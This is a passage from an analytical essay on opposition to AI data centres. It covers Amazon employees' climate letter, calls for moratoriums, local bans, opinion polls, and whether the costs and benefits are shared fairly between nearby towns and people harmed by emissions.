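None of these four puts a price on carbon, and a data centre with its own gas turbines could satisfy them all without capturing any of its CO2. Yet the principle behind them, that whoever causes a cost should pay it, is the usual argument for a carbon price. Microsoft's *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) says communities "should not bear the costs" of AI infrastructure, a phrase that isn't limited to power bills.

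### Dissent at Amazon

Amazon employees have pressed the company about its carbon emissions as well as jobs. In late November 2025 the staff group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published its *AI Open Letter* to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and his senior team. The signatories accused Amazon of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI" and objected to an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach". They asked for a public plan to run every data centre on renewable power, a say for ordinary staff in how Amazon uses AI, and a promise that its AI would not serve violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

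More than 1,000 Amazon employees, from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians, signed an open letter without giving their names publicly (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). They make up fewer than one in a thousand of Amazon's roughly 1.53 million employees. More than 4,000 people outside the company added their support.

Amazon told Paoli it was "categorically false" that the company had abandoned its climate commitments, citing two nuclear agreements and more than 600 renewable projects. Amazon still has its 2040 pledge, so the letter's wording is too strong as a description of company policy. But its emissions rose 6% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, and a company can easily leave a pledge in place when the deadline is years away.

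On 3 June 2026, three Amazon software engineers supported tighter regulation at a Seattle city hearing. *Big Tech is desperate* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes one of them, Patrick Schloesser, who contrasted Amazon's $200 billion of capital spending with its 30,000 corporate layoffs in eight months. His colleague Liesl Wigand argued that local governments and residents should set the terms for building. The council approved a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Amazon said it respected its employees' right to speak and had no plans to build in the city.

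Two weeks later the three engineers said that Amazon had breached a Seattle ordinance by questioning them about their testimony (Claims Journal, *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls*, 2026). They also accused the company of threatening their jobs (Moon, *Amazon is investigating three employees who spoke out*, 2026). If they are right, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees agree with the letter. The campaign was still going in November, when the Financial Times interviewed a dozen current and former employees (Faisal, *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning*, 2026).

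### Calls for a pause

On 8 December 2025 the campaign group Food & Water Watch sent Congress a letter from more than 230 organisations, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth US. Most of the others are small state and local groups. In the letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), they ask for a halt to the approval and construction of data centres until "adequate regulations" protect communities and the environment. They are asking for less than a permanent ban, but they don't specify which regulations would be adequate.

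Even these groups list climate change third among five harms, after electricity and water use and before bills and lost jobs. The subtitle of Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the letter, mentions energy, water and utility costs but not climate.

Their weakest claim is that data centres "largely" drove a 21.3% rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. But general inflation over those years was about 16%, and grid repairs and fuel prices also pushed rates up. Local effects can still be large, and Schmidt puts the increase at up to 25% in areas with many data centres.

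State and local governments have acted faster than Congress:

- Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, voted in June for a permanent ban, with 86% in favour.
- Denver's mayor had announced a pause by March.
- Pennsylvania's governor signed an order in August that set affordability, environmental and community requirements and took AI data centres off a fast track for permits.
- Texas's governor ordered regulators to scrutinise data centres before connecting them to the grid. Its operator had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, over five times the state's record peak demand.
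- California's new laws make data centres pay for the infrastructure that serves them and a larger share of wildfire costs, reports Lawrence (2026), in *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs*.

Osmonbekov reports that by July local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states, and that local resistance had blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion.

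The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, defends state moratoriums on data centres as a way to allow time to write rules. It cites a pause on new data-centre connections to the utility AEP Ohio. That pause lasted until July 2025, when regulators approved a tariff that makes new data centres pay for most of the power they reserve.

But a community that rejects a data centre can still end up with one. The board and planning commission of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion Stargate data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead. A small town that can't afford to fight such a lawsuit has little power to refuse, even though it has the formal right.

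Letting residents refuse a data centre can also raise emissions. Seattle gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, so a data centre that the city turns away may end up on a grid that burns more gas. However, the five large complexes that developers had proposed there might have forced the city to buy dirtier power from elsewhere. A moratorium protects the people who adopt it, but its effect on emissions depends on where the developer goes next.

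### What the polls measure

Opposition is widespread in the United States, but the polls measure different things, and Osmonbekov reports neither their exact questions nor their sample sizes.

| Pollster | Who | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Americans | Building data centres in their own area | 7 in 10 opposed, 48% strongly |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | People who had heard a lot about data centres | Effect on household energy costs | 67% said mostly bad |
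| Fox News, 2026 | Registered voters | Data centres | Most opposed, including 60% of Republicans |

Gallup's result is the most relevant to consent because it concerns people's own area. But many people oppose any large development near their home, including wind farms. The poll doesn't show whether they would accept a data centre that lowered their taxes or ran entirely on solar power, and terms like these might win more support.

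Only 8% of the opponents live near a data centre. Executives could take this to mean that most of the hostility comes from news coverage, or it may mean that people oppose data centres because they have seen what happened to other towns. The figure doesn't show which explanation is right. The Pew result has a similar problem, because people who have heard a lot about data centres may have heard mostly complaints.

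The Fox News result matters most for politics because 53% of Trump's "MAGA" supporters oppose data centres, which he champions. Their opposition helps explain why the White House, which favours rapid building, asked companies to sign a pledge about bills. None of the three results measures how much extra warming people would accept in return for AI.

### Whether the arrangement is fair

Most of the people who decide to build data centres, and who profit most from them, do not live beside them or face the worst climate damage. Critics consider this unfair even if the total benefits exceed the total harm. Some of the people harmed have far more power to refuse than others.

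| Who bears a cost | Main cost | Power to refuse | What companies have offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of a site | Noise, exhaust, pressure on water | Some, through local votes and permits | Taxes, jobs, water projects |
| Customers of the same utility | Higher bills | Some, through regulators and elections | To pay for the power and grid upgrades |
| People most exposed to climate change, many in poor countries | Heat, floods, lost harvests | Almost none | Nothing specific |
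| People not yet born | Warming that lasts for centuries | None | Nothing specific |

Companies have promised the most to the people who can stop them. This is probably deliberate, since Smith called charging the public "politically unrealistic" as well as unfair. The companies' climate pledges are meant to help everyone in the table, but their emissions are currently rising.

Nadella in effect replies that AI's benefits spread widely too. He told Fink that the models' outputs are available almost everywhere at once, unlike early personal computers, and that half of Microsoft's capital spending is outside the United States. His favourite example is a farmer in rural India who, early in 2023, used a chatbot in his own language to find out about farm subsidies and had it fill in a form. He also said that the boom would be a bubble unless AI's benefits were "much more evenly spread". Fink was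 less sure, and cited research showing that most adoption so far had been in educated economies.

The farmer in Nadella's story gains if the chatbot gets him a subsidy and loses if hotter weather ruins his crop, so whether the outcome is fair to him depends on how large the gain and the loss are. The story includes neither amount, and it doesn't show how many farmers have had the same help. Millions of farmers who never use a chatbot will face the same heat.

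Tax revenue is the stronger reply for people who live near a site. Microsoft's main example is Quincy, a small farming town in Washington state where it has built more than twenty data centres since 2008. Over two decades, the county's annual property tax revenue rose from roughly $60 million to more than $180 million. The town has opened a new medical centre and renovated its high school, and the share of residents below the poverty line fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023.

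Smith attributes the fall in poverty to the data centres, but poverty also fell nationally over that decade, though by much less, and he does not compare Quincy with similar towns. Microsoft also chose the example. Still, a tripling of tax revenue is a real benefit to people who live near the buildings. Towns that waive property taxes to attract a data centre give up much of that revenue, so Microsoft's promise not to ask for reductions is one of the most valuable in its plan. But tax revenue in Quincy does not help people elsewhere who are harmed by the emissions.

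Executives could make a better argument about consent than they usually do. No airline, steelworks or hospital has the agreement of everyone its emissions affect, and requiring it would rule out nearly all economic activity. Governments normally settle such conflicts by limiting the harm, taxing it or compensating the people who lose out. Americans who object to a data centre can turn, however imperfectly, to a planning board, a utility regulator or an election, but a farmer in Mozambique has no comparable way to object to emissions from turbines in Texas. The Paris Agreement lets each government set its own targets, and the United States has withdrawn from it.

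Compensation doesn't need a treaty, though. At $190 a tonne, Microsoft's reported emissions do about $3.8 billion of damage a year. The company could pay that much into funds that help poor countries adapt to warming, much as it volunteered to cover its electricity costs before any federal law required it to. This would give the people affected something for the damage, although they would still have had no say in the emissions.
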